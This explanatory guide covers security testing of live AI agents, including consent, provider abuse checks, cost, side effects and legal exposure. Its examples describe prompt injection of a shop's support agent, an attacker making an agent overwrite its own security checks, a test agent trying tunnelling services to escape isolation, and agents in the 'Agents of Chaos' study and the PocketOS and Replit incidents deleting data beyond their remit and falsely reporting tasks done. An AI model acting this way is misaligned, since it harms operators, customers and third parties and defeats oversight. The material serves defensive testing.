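# Security testing of live AI agents: permission, provider abuse detection, cost, unintended actions and staging

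## What happens when a live agent is probed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. Security testing consists largely of probing the running agent. A tester sends it input that a hostile stranger might send and checks whether it does something it should not. A probe is one such input or a planned series of them. Practitioners often call this process red teaming.

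An online shop might have an agent on its support desk that reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders, issues refunds and sends email. The shop is the operator, meaning that it deploys the agent and holds the account the agent uses to reach its language model. The model runs on the machines of a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The shop's software sends requests to the model's endpoint, a network address that accepts them. The agent also has an endpoint, which in this case is the shop's contact form. The version of the agent that answers real customers is the production system. A careful shop also keeps a staging environment, a copy of the production system used for tests and kept separate from real customers, data and services.

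When a shop's agent refunds an order, the model only produces text, and the shop's software acts on that text to move the money. This matters for nearly everything that can go wrong in a test. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange in five steps. The shop's application sends the model a request with a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and the values to pass to it, such as the refund tool and an order number. The application runs the code for that tool and sends the result back to the model, which then either writes a reply for the customer or makes another tool call. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach agents, therefore treats the model as an untrusted source of code whose output the operator must validate before running anything.

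The central attack in this field is prompt injection, in which someone places text in what the agent reads and the agent takes it as an instruction. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to how current agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single model input, with no firm line between them. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of an office assistant summarising a user's email, where one message contains an order to forward all future mail to an outside address. The shop's agent is more exposed than most because every ticket is written by a stranger and the agent has to read it to do its job.

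### The path of one probe

Suppose the tester writes a ticket about a late parcel. Halfway down, the ticket instructs the agent to refund the order in full and to email the details of the shop's ten most recent customers to an outside mailbox. A harness, the program that sends probes, records what happens and scores the outcome, submits the ticket through the contact form. The answers to who pays, who can read the text and what can change differ from stage to stage:

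| Stage | Who pays | Who can see the text | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness submits the ticket | Tester | Tester | Nothing yet |
| Shop's application stores it and builds a request | Shop | Support staff, engineers | The ticket database |
| Provider's input checks | Shop, for some blocked requests | Provider's classifiers, sometimes its reviewers | The standing of the shop's account |
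| Model | Shop, by length of text | Provider | Nothing outside the provider |
| Tool call reaches the shop's application | Shop | Shop | Order records |
| Outside service acts | Shop: the refund and any fees | Payment company, mail company, recipient of the email | Money, mailboxes |
| Provider's output checks on the reply | Shop, for text already produced | Provider | The reply, the standing of the account |
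| Log | Shop and tester | Anyone with access to the log | The record only |

The harness costs little to run unless it uses a language model to write its attacks, as Zhu and Yang's method does. A second model drafts the malicious text, and the harness measures how far the agent followed the attacker's path and uses that measurement to improve the next draft. If the second model is hosted, the tester also pays for it, and a second provider receives the attack text.

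The shop's application adds instructions and tool definitions to the ticket and sends everything to the provider. Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text, and OpenAI counts tool definitions as input tokens. The shop therefore pays for the refund tool's description in every request, whether or not the agent uses the tool.

Automated checks at the provider then examine the text. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes filters on both the prompt and the model's output, for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. The filters can check for a user's own attempts to break the rules and for instructions that a third party has hidden in a document. A blocked prompt returns an error. Under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal instead arrives as a successful response with a marker inside it, sometimes partway through an answer. If the shop has switched on the fallback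 option, another Claude model may answer instead. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model can also add its own filter, and Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes one for images of child sexual abuse. These checks apply to testers too, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

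A test that uses real tickets can also leave customers' details in the provider's logs, next to the attack text. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's abuse-detection logs may contain prompts and responses, and it keeps them for up to 30 days by default. An operator can request zero data retention, which keeps customer content out of these logs, but this requires prior approval.

The provider's output checks apply to each response from the model, and the first response in this case is the tool call. If it passes, the shop's application immediately issues the refund through the payment company. The application then sends the result back to the model and gets the reply to the customer, so a filter that blocks this reply acts too late to stop the refund. Changes like this, which remain after the run (one attempt at the attack) has ended, are side effects. The provider's privacy terms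 do not cover them either. OpenAI notes that data sent to third-party services falls under those services' own retention policies, so zero data retention at the provider does not remove customer details from a stranger's mailbox.

The tester uses the log to find out what happened, because the agent's reply is poor evidence. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, warns that an agent may claim to have used a tool without having called it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which builds test scenarios around ten independently developed agent applications, adds the opposite case, in which the attack has effects that the reply leaves out. In its shop application, the attacker is a third-party seller who can post a product review and tries to make a buyer's agent email the customer's account and order details to the seller. The scoring program checks the outgoing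 mail for actual customer data and ignores the agent's account of events.

### How this differs from other security tests

Security testers who had assessed a consumer assistant wrote on Mondaq that when you jailbreak a chatbot, or talk it out of its rules, "you get words". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes testing an agent as checking whether some sequence of inputs draws out a harmful action.

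The harmful action usually has several steps. In the shop's case, the agent has to look up the order, issue the refund, find the customer details and send the email. Zhu and Yang measure how far an agent gets through such a sequence, because an attack can fail at the end after the agent has completed most of the steps. On a live system, a harness may score a run as a failed attack because the agent never sent the email, even though it issued the refund.

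Penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises specialists to break into its systems as an intruder would, is a closer comparison. The testers on Mondaq borrow a good deal from it and begin by deciding on the test accounts, the data within reach, the prohibited actions and the conditions for stopping. The assumption that one attempt settles the question applies poorly to agents, because a language model's output can differ between attempts with the same input, while a flaw in ordinary software usually gives the same result.

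CAISI's staff measured the effect of repeating an attack by attempting each of five malicious tasks 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The model was a Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to any agent on sale today, but the same arithmetic applies to other agents. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. A single run in which the late-parcel ticket does no harm is therefore very weak evidence that the shop is safe from it.

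By the same formula, if every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, CAISI's success rate would have reached almost 100% after 25 attempts. It reached only 80%, which suggests that some attacks had little or no chance of success however often the staff repeated them. An average over several attacks doesn't show this, so testers need to run each scenario (one attack goal with its set-up) repeatedly to see it.

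Repeating a stock attack is also not enough. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for that model, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026), written for the organiser of a later public competition, Gray Swan, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that no model withstood them all. Each model faced roughly 21,000 attempts on average, so it is less surprising that each failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the more useful finding that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that more capable models were not always more robust.

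Tests need repeated runs, which multiply every entry in the table above. Running the late-parcel ticket 25 times can produce 25 refunds, 25 emails full of customer details and more than 25 requests that the provider's classifiers could flag.

### Four risks and who bears them

The provider may suspend the account used for the test. OpenAI, for example, may temporarily revoke a whole organisation's access to certain models if its requests carry no safety identifier, a label for the end user behind each request. An outside tester who uses their own account would lose access to it. If the test runs on the shop's production account, a suspension would take down the support desk, and customers with lost parcels would have to wait.

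Testing can also run up a large bill, which the operator normally pays. Model charges alone are often modest. Suppose a run makes four requests, each with 5,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At OpenAI's list prices in late September 2026, that run costs about 5 cents on GPT-6 Sol and 26 cents on the larger GPT-6 Astra. A single real refund of $40 costs as much as about 770 of the GPT-6 Sol runs. Runs that do not end are the greater danger. Dehghantanha lists "Denial of Cash" attacks, which aim solely to run up the operator's costs, for example with prompts that keep the agent in a loop. The better a tester's probe for that weakness works, the more money the test will cost.

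Side effects affect more people than the first two risks do. The shop loses the refund, the customers lose control of their details, and the owner of the outside mailbox receives data they may not have asked for. The tester's results can also suffer, because an attack can alter stored data that later runs inherit, as Zhou and colleagues point out. For example, an order that the agent refunded in the first run is no longer a fair target for the second.

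Isolation can also fail, leaving a test environment that is thought to be sealed with a working connection to the outside. The cause can be as simple as a production mail password in a copied settings file. The agent can also find a way out. In the assessment described on Mondaq, the testers had asked an agent for an outside connection, and when the first route failed, the agent tried several network-tunnelling services on its own. The account comes from the testers and does not name the product, so outsiders cannot check it. If it is accurate, an isolation plan has to allow for an agent that looks for gaps. Failed isolation is worst for third parties, who have not agreed to the test, and the damage may go on for longer because nobody is watching for real effects in an environment they think is sealed.

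A good staging environment prevents most side effects, but its probes normally still go to the real model provider. In *GreyZone*, for example, Zhou and colleagues ran ten applications locally and replaced outside dependencies where necessary, using an emulator for Gmail and a simulated backend for a stock-trading service. They left the model's address as a setting in each application's configuration. An operator that runs its own model can point this setting at its own machines and avoid involving an outside provider. The shop in the example has no such model, and if it substituted a different one it would be testing a different agent. Its staging copy therefore sends every probe to the same provider as the production system, perhaps through the same account. The requests need not reveal that the refund tool is now a stub, a stand-in that returns a plausible answer and changes nothing. To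 the provider's checks, the probes look like an attack on a working shop, and the provider charges for them at the usual rate.

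## Whose permission a test needs and what the agreement should say

Even probes in staging reach the model provider, so the shop cannot give all the permission a test needs. A tester may also need consent from the cloud host whose machines run the shop's software, and from the payment and mail companies behind the agent's tools. Each company can consent only to what happens on its own systems.

A test described as red teaming may or may not have the permission of the organisation it targets. In traditional security, a red team has authority from the organisation it attacks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) use the term in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* for tests by outsiders who may not have explicit consent.

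### Three testers and the consents they need

The shop's own staff have the least to arrange. A manager who is responsible for the support desk can approve the test in writing. The shop gives an engineer access to the refund tool to keep it running, so that access doesn't count as approval for the test. The shop's contract with the provider still governs every request on the account, no matter who wrote the ticket that triggered it.

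A hired team needs the same approval in a contract, signed by someone with authority over the systems. If the team's harness uses a hosted model to write attacks, that traffic runs on the team's own account under a second set of provider terms, which the shop cannot waive.

An outsider with an ordinary customer account is in the weakest position. The contact form is for customers' questions about their parcels, and it would be a stretch to treat it as permission to attack the agent. The outsider needs written consent from the shop or a published programme that lists the agent as a target. The outsider's ticket also reaches the model through the shop's account, so that account could be suspended if the provider objects to the ticket, even if the provider has promised to leave the outsider's own account with it alone.

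| Tester | Shop | Model provider | Cloud host | Payment, mail and other services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's staff | Written approval from a responsible manager | Terms of the shop's account | Host's rules for customers who test | Test mode, or the service's consent |
| Hired team | Signed contract and rules of engagement | Terms of the shop's account, and of the team's own if it uses a model | Same rules, which the shop should pass on | Same, with the team named in any consent |
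| Outsider | Published programme that lists the agent, or written consent | Terms of the shop's account, which the outsider has probably never seen | Same rules, with no contract to rely on | No consent unless the service gives it directly |

The shop can let a tester trick the agent into using the refund tool to call the payment company with the shop's own credentials, since the shop could make that call itself. But it cannot permit anyone to search the payment company's servers for weaknesses. Its agreement with the tester also doesn't release it from promises it has made to the payment company, such as a promise not to submit sham transactions.

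OpenAI (2026) applies the same principle in its Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting ways to abuse its products. The programme includes reports about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Tests of that kind "must comply with the terms of service of any third parties".

The model provider and the cloud host may be different companies. A business that uses Claude through Google Cloud, for instance, has to read Google's terms as well as Anthropic's.

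### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

In early 2024, when most researchers were still testing chatbots, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited common methods of safety research, such as jailbreaks. Cohere permitted adversarial attacks if the tester reported any forbidden output immediately, but it made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary that several of the same researchers wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

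OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered some legal protection, but mainly for traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to an account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. For researchers who lost an account, Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot count the cases or judge whether the companies had good reason. It does describe the case of an artist whose work showed that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation.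 The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

Companies would make two commitments under the proposal. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its vulnerability disclosure policy (its rules for finding and reporting flaws). It would also treat such research as authorised under US anti-hacking law and waive the terms of use that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an open appeals process, and restore any account it had suspended for good-faith work. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end the research by closing the researcher's account.

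People who misuse a model could also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer judges afterwards. Anyone claiming it would have to show that they had obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, which a fraudster could not do.

That reply is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the facts are known, but weaker for suspensions, which providers use to stop harm in progress. When a provider has to decide, a researcher's requests can look exactly like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the difficult part, and they suggest that researchers register their plans in advance. The provider could then compare a flagged account with its registration, and suspend the account if it had none. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, and would be responsible for any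 misuse by those they vouched for. The proposal includes no trial of this system, and Longpre and colleagues say the trade-offs need more empirical study.

The scheme would also do little for the shop, because one condition for keeping a flagged account open is a link to a recognised academic or research institution. The shop's staff and most hired teams have no such link.

### What bounties and safe harbours cover in 2026

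Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the limits unclear. In June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) presented the argument to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, cites that memo among the recommendations behind its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text launched in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Any organisation with a HackerOne programme can adopt the text, which covers probing a model's behaviour, getting round its safety measures and testing its robustness.

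HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guide to the scheme, describes the protection for AI research as separate from the company's older safe harbour for conventional security research. The older one is on by default in new programmes, but the organisation has to switch on the AI version, so a tester should check which of them applies. The guide also states that "Adopting a Safe Harbor does not change the program scopes", so if the shop's programme lists its website but not the support agent, the agent is still not a permitted target. Researchers "will not be subject to legal action from that organization", which means the one that adopted the text. If the shop adopts it, the shop has promised not to sue, but the model provider, the cloud host and the payment company have not.

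Companies also write their own definitions of good-faith research, and small differences in wording can matter. HackerOne defines it as work designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM (2025) adds harm to IBM itself. A test that hurt nobody outside the company but ran up a large bill, or took a service down for an afternoon, could plausibly meet HackerOne's definition but not IBM's.

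Model providers' bounties cover their own products. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of prompt injection that leads to a harmful action or a leak of sensitive information. The announcement gives OpenAI products such as ChatGPT Agent as examples and does not extend the programme to a shop's support desk that runs on an OpenAI model. The behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time, which excludes an attack that works one time in twenty, even if repeated attempts make it dangerous.

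Jailbreaks are outside the public programme, but OpenAI handles some of them in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. It took applications from April to June and covered one model in one desktop application. Acceptance into such a campaign doesn't give researchers permission to try the same prompt elsewhere.

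For a test of the shop's agent, the terms of the shop's own provider account matter more than any bounty. The 2024 comparison is too old to rely on, so before the test the shop should read the provider's current usage policy and service terms and check what they prohibit under names such as jailbreaking, bypassing safeguards or adversarial testing. If the wording leaves any doubt, the shop should describe the test to the provider and ask for a written answer, and also ask whether a verified-access programme for security testers applies.

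### Legal exposure

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits over access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but this policy guides only federal prosecutors and does not prevent private lawsuits. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant its AI safe harbour to build on that policy. A company that offers a safe harbour can promise not to sue, but it cannot prevent a prosecution.

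A second US law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to study harmful output from generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. According to the Federal Register notice (2024), the Register concluded that the researchers' difficulties arose from "third-party control of online platforms rather than the operation of section 1201". An exemption would not have stopped a provider from closing an account.

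The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, had supported an exemption. It thought that section 1201 did not cover most of the research but that certain prompts might count as circumvention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that the refusal helped researchers by clarifying that their techniques do not violate section 1201. That may be right, but the reasoning behind a refusal gives researchers less protection than an exemption would. The existing exemption for conventional security research requires either a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation. Someone testing a hosted agent has acquired no device, so they can qualify only with the owner's authorisation.

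The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the first deadline for comments on ten proposed classes of exemption. Any exemptions granted would apply from October 2027, too late for a test planned now.

In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer's operation, including reckless ones. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. The shop can therefore consent only for what it controls. As enacted, the Act contains no defence for good-faith research.

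Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right" where the intruder breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Authorisation from the owner or another right holder normally makes the access lawful. The offences are set out in national law and differ between countries, so a test that spans two countries needs to be checked against the law of both.

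Privacy law creates a separate legal risk for the operator. Under the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. HackerOne argues that clear prior authorisation may help to distinguish research from a reportable breach under some privacy laws, but acknowledges that the law is uncertain. This gives the shop another reason to sign the agreement before testing starts.

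### Casco's test of sixteen live agents

There is no public record of a written agreement for one widely discussed test from 2025. Rene Brandel runs Casco, a start-up that sells security tests of AI agents. In mid-April that year, he attacked 16 publicly accessible agents built by companies in his own batch at Y Combinator, an investor that funds start-ups in groups. *We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents* (Brandel, 2025) reports that he broke into seven of them. In a conference talk, *How we hacked YC Spring 2025 batch's AI agents* (Brandel, 2025), he describes setting a 30-minute timer for each agent, or about eight hours in total.

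His tests had real effects. In one product, he took a user's ID from a demonstration video and used it to retrieve a person's email address, documents and messages. In another, he had the agent overwrite the file that contained its security checks, then took an access token from the cloud environment and used it to query the company's customer data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A third agent had a tool that fetched a template from a private code repository. When he gave the tool an address he controlled, it sent him the repository's credentials.

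Brandel mentions no prior consent from the operators in either account. He says he informed the founders afterwards, in one case immediately, and that the companies have since fixed the flaws. He chose agents that were already live, and he told his audience that Casco wanted "a splashy headline" for its launch inside Y Combinator. The founders were his batch mates, so there may have been an informal understanding that he left out. Going by the public evidence, though, these were unannounced attacks on production systems that held real users' data, and it would be a mistake to cite them as authorised testing.

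Consent from the founders would also not have covered everyone affected. The second attack ran through Google's cloud and the third tried to get credentials for a code host, and both companies have their own terms. The users whose messages and records were accessible had no say either.

Longpre and colleagues ask researchers who come across other people's data to stop, report it and delete their copies. Brandel says that in the second case he went on from the token to the database. The finding is valuable because seven break-ins out of sixteen is a high rate for half an hour's work on each, even among very young companies. Casco could have learned most of this with brief written permission from each founder, and it could have withheld the date of the attack so that nobody fixed problems beforehand.

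### Rules of engagement for the support agent

Rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may attack, how and when they may do it, and when they must stop. Longpre and colleagues list duties that are a good starting point for this agreement. Researchers must test only the systems in scope, avoid disrupting them, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

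An agreement to test an agent needs some additions. The duty to leave other people's data alone would, taken literally, forbid the late-parcel ticket, which tests whether the agent gives away customers' details. The shop can avoid this by filling the staging copy with invented customers. A written rule also binds only the testers, and the agent may do something nobody planned, so the shop should block each forbidden action in software as well. Deleting data is also harder, because the tester cannot delete the copy in the provider's logs.

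For a first test in staging, the shop's rules could look like this, with figures that are only examples:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Targets | The staging copy of the support agent, through its contact form, with 50 invented customers. The live agent and all systems of the provider, cloud host, payment company and mail company are off limits. |
| People and permissions | Two named testers. Attach the manager's signed approval, the provider's written answer and the terms of any outside service in the test. |
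| Forbidden actions | No real refunds. No email except to two mailboxes that the testers control. No changes to production data. No probes meant to exhaust money or computing power. |
| Hours | Weekdays from 10:00 to 16:00, while the shop's engineer is on duty. |
| Spending limit | $200 in model charges, with a pause for review at $150. |
| Contacts | The engineer, who can halt the test without asking anyone; the manager who signed; the provider's support desk. Give a phone number for the first two. |
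| Stop conditions | Stop at once if a real customer's data appears, if a message or payment leaves staging for an address not on the list, if the provider sends a warning or restricts the account, if logging fails, or if the agent does something that nobody can explain. |
| Data found | Open nothing further. Tell the engineer within an hour where the data appeared and what kind it is. Delete the testers' copies once the shop confirms that it has what it needs, and list any copies left in outside logs. Keep details of the flaw confidential for 90 days. |

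## How a probe causes real damage through the agent's tools

The sample rules of engagement forbid issuing real refunds and emailing strangers, but the late-parcel ticket is meant to make the support agent do both. On a live system, a successful probe causes the harm it tests for. If the ticket works, the shop loses money before the tester sees the result.

Penetration testers can often stop before doing damage. Once they have shown that a stolen password opens a database, they don't need to empty it. Similarly, the testers described on Mondaq got an agent to write a plan for attacking its own surroundings but didn't execute it, because the finding was that the agent would write it. Stopping early is harder when the test is whether an agent will issue a refund. The tester finds out only when the model produces the tool call, and the shop's application normally runs that call at once. The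 shop therefore has to change what sits behind the tool before the test, so that the tester can record the call without issuing a refund.

More effective attacks cause more damage on live systems. Zhu and Yang describe an agent asked to pay a bill that contains hidden instructions to transfer as much money as possible to the attacker. On a set of workplace-chat tasks, their method of writing attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best competing automated method. They tested it in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace, so the attacks caused no real losses. On a live system, the same improvement would mean about a third more attacks with real consequences.

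### The kinds of side effect

Suppose the ticket gets the agent to issue a $40 refund. If the money goes to a tester's card, the tester can pay it back, though the shop may lose the fees. If the order belongs to a real customer, the shop needs help from the customer or the payment company to get the money back. The refund appears in the payment company's records almost immediately, but a shop that checks its accounts once a month may take weeks to notice.

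Email is worse because the shop cannot take back a sent message. The outgoing mail log lists each message, and a recipient may complain within minutes. Others will ignore the message or never see it, so a lack of complaints doesn't mean no email was sent.

The shop can restore a deleted record only from a copy that the same deletion could not reach. If the record belongs to a customer with an open order, someone will notice it is gone within hours. The loss of a two-year-old order may go unnoticed until a tax inspection, and by then the last backup containing it may have expired.

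Private data in test logs is the hardest effect to spot. When the agent looks up ten customers, their details go to the model and into the harness's log, while the support desk carries on as usual. The logged copy may go unnoticed until somebody audits the log or attaches it to a test report. The shop can delete its own copy and wait for the provider's to expire, but it cannot undo someone having read the details.

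Some agents keep notes between sessions, so a probe can leave text that affects the agent's behavior in later sessions. A planted note telling a shop's agent to refund late parcels without checking would affect honest customers for as long as it stayed in memory, and each refund would look ordinary. Deleting the note is easy once someone finds it, but the shop then has to review every session since the probe.

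An agent can also get stuck in a loop, for example if it emails a customer whose automatic reply opens a new ticket, which the agent then answers. An engineer can stop the loop quickly but still has to clear up the tickets and messages. A fast loop shows up as a full disk, a slow service or a rising bill, but a slow one can run unnoticed for days.

Finally, other systems react to what the agent does. A refund may trigger a return notice to the warehouse and a sales tax adjustment in the accounts software. Reversing the payment does not reverse those entries, and the error may first appear in a system that the support staff never open. Other agents can also pass on effects. To show how an attack could spread from one user to another, the testers on Mondaq had an agent write a message containing a hidden instruction meant to hijack a second agent that read it.

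### "Agents of Chaos": six agents and twenty researchers

Most of these effects appeared in an early 2026 experiment that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory, scheduled tasks and tools. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email account and memory files, as well as access to the chat service Discord. Each could also run any shell command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents, mostly by writing to them in ordinary language.

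One researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure, it proposed resetting its whole email setup, asked the researcher, not its owner, to confirm, and went ahead. The owner, who had not agreed to any of this, had to reinstall the email software by hand. Ash reported that the email was gone, but it was still in the mailbox at the email provider.

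Agents disclosed private data when researchers asked for it indirectly. An agent named Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the emails instead, Jarvis returned them with the number and bank details unredacted. The researchers had invented those details for the test. In another conversation, an agent named Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine.

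One researcher gained lasting control over Ash through its memory. The researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the Discord server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special instructions. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server when asked to enforce a planted list of bans, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

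A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. The charge was trivial, since three runs of the late-parcel ticket would use roughly as many. The processes that tests left running mattered more. In a related test, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. Another researcher put a mail server out of service with about ten emails, each carrying a 10 MB attachment.

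Several attacks relied on social pressure or a false identity. One researcher complained that Ash had named them in a public post, and won one concession after another until Ash agreed to leave the server. Another changed their Discord name to match the owner's. Ash detected the impersonation in the channel where they had already spoken, but in a new private channel it accepted the false owner, deleted its memory and configuration files and handed over administrative control. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to have Ash email its contacts a false accusation against a named man. Participants began asking about the message within minutes.

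The agents also resisted some attacks. One rejected instructions hidden in images and encoded text, and more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Another refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly, though it had the technical access.

The virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers but did not restrict what the agents sent out. The agents' email accounts were real, and Ash also posted on Moltbook, a public social network for agents. After Ash described the password episode there, an agent from outside the laboratory listed Ash as an offender for credential theft. Likewise, the support agent could run in a sealed container and still email the whole customer list if its mail tool had a working password.

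Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example of each, and did not try to measure how often they occur. Readers cannot calculate a rate from the published account because it leaves out some unsuccessful attempts. The cases also cannot be used to rank the two models, because the researchers gave the agents different tests. Ash appears in most of the worst episodes, but that may be because it received the most attention.

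The permissive set-up also limits how far the findings apply to other agents. An agent with four narrow tools, for example, cannot wipe its own mail software. The experiment may also have missed problems that arise when agents work unattended, because scheduled tasks often failed to run and people started most of the agents' actions. The failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, since several researchers had tried the identity trick before one found a version that worked. The team published the Discord conversations, so readers can check the accounts. The study is useful for deciding what to look for in a test, but it is a poor guide to how likely each problem is.

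### Damage without an attacker

Agents have also destroyed production data in ordinary work. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

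Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. He says Railway offered no way to limit a token to one task. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but he accepts that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the token had far more power than its job required, so the separation between staging and production gave no protection.

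The two accounts also differ on the backups. Crane thought they had been deleted with the volume, and he restored a three-month-old copy. Railway kept separate disaster backups and later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. For more than 30 hours, though, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings, and the payment company kept billing PocketOS clients who were missing from the restored database. Railway now keeps volumes deleted through that route for 48 hours before removing them permanently.

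The agent had written instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. The token and the deletion command are better evidence of what happened than the agent's "confession" that it had broken this rule, which Crane emphasizes, because a model will usually produce reasons when someone asks for them. Instructions also failed in an earlier case. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives.

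A person watching the agent may also miss the mistake. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes losing the systems behind DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, in February 2026. He was using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of everything it manages. He had left that list on his old laptop, so Terraform began to build a second copy of everything. He stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old files across, and the agent unpacked them and replaced the new list with the old one. The agent then proposed having Terraform destroy everything on the list. Grigorev let it run because this seemed logical to him.

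The list now described the production systems, which held two and a half years of coursework. The deletion also removed the automatic backups Grigorev could see. Amazon's support staff found one he could not see and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands and for relying on backups he had never fully tested. Fortune (2026) also traced the loss to the move to a new laptop.

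It is unclear how common such accidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of harm without an attacker, but Cyera sells protection against such accidents, and the count doesn't show how often they happen. Companies also dispute the cause. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* linked a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, while Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. The shop has to check what its agent can reach in either case.

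### Grading the support agent's tools

Before the first probe, the shop should list every tool the agent has and grade each one on whether the shop can undo what it does and how far the effect can spread.

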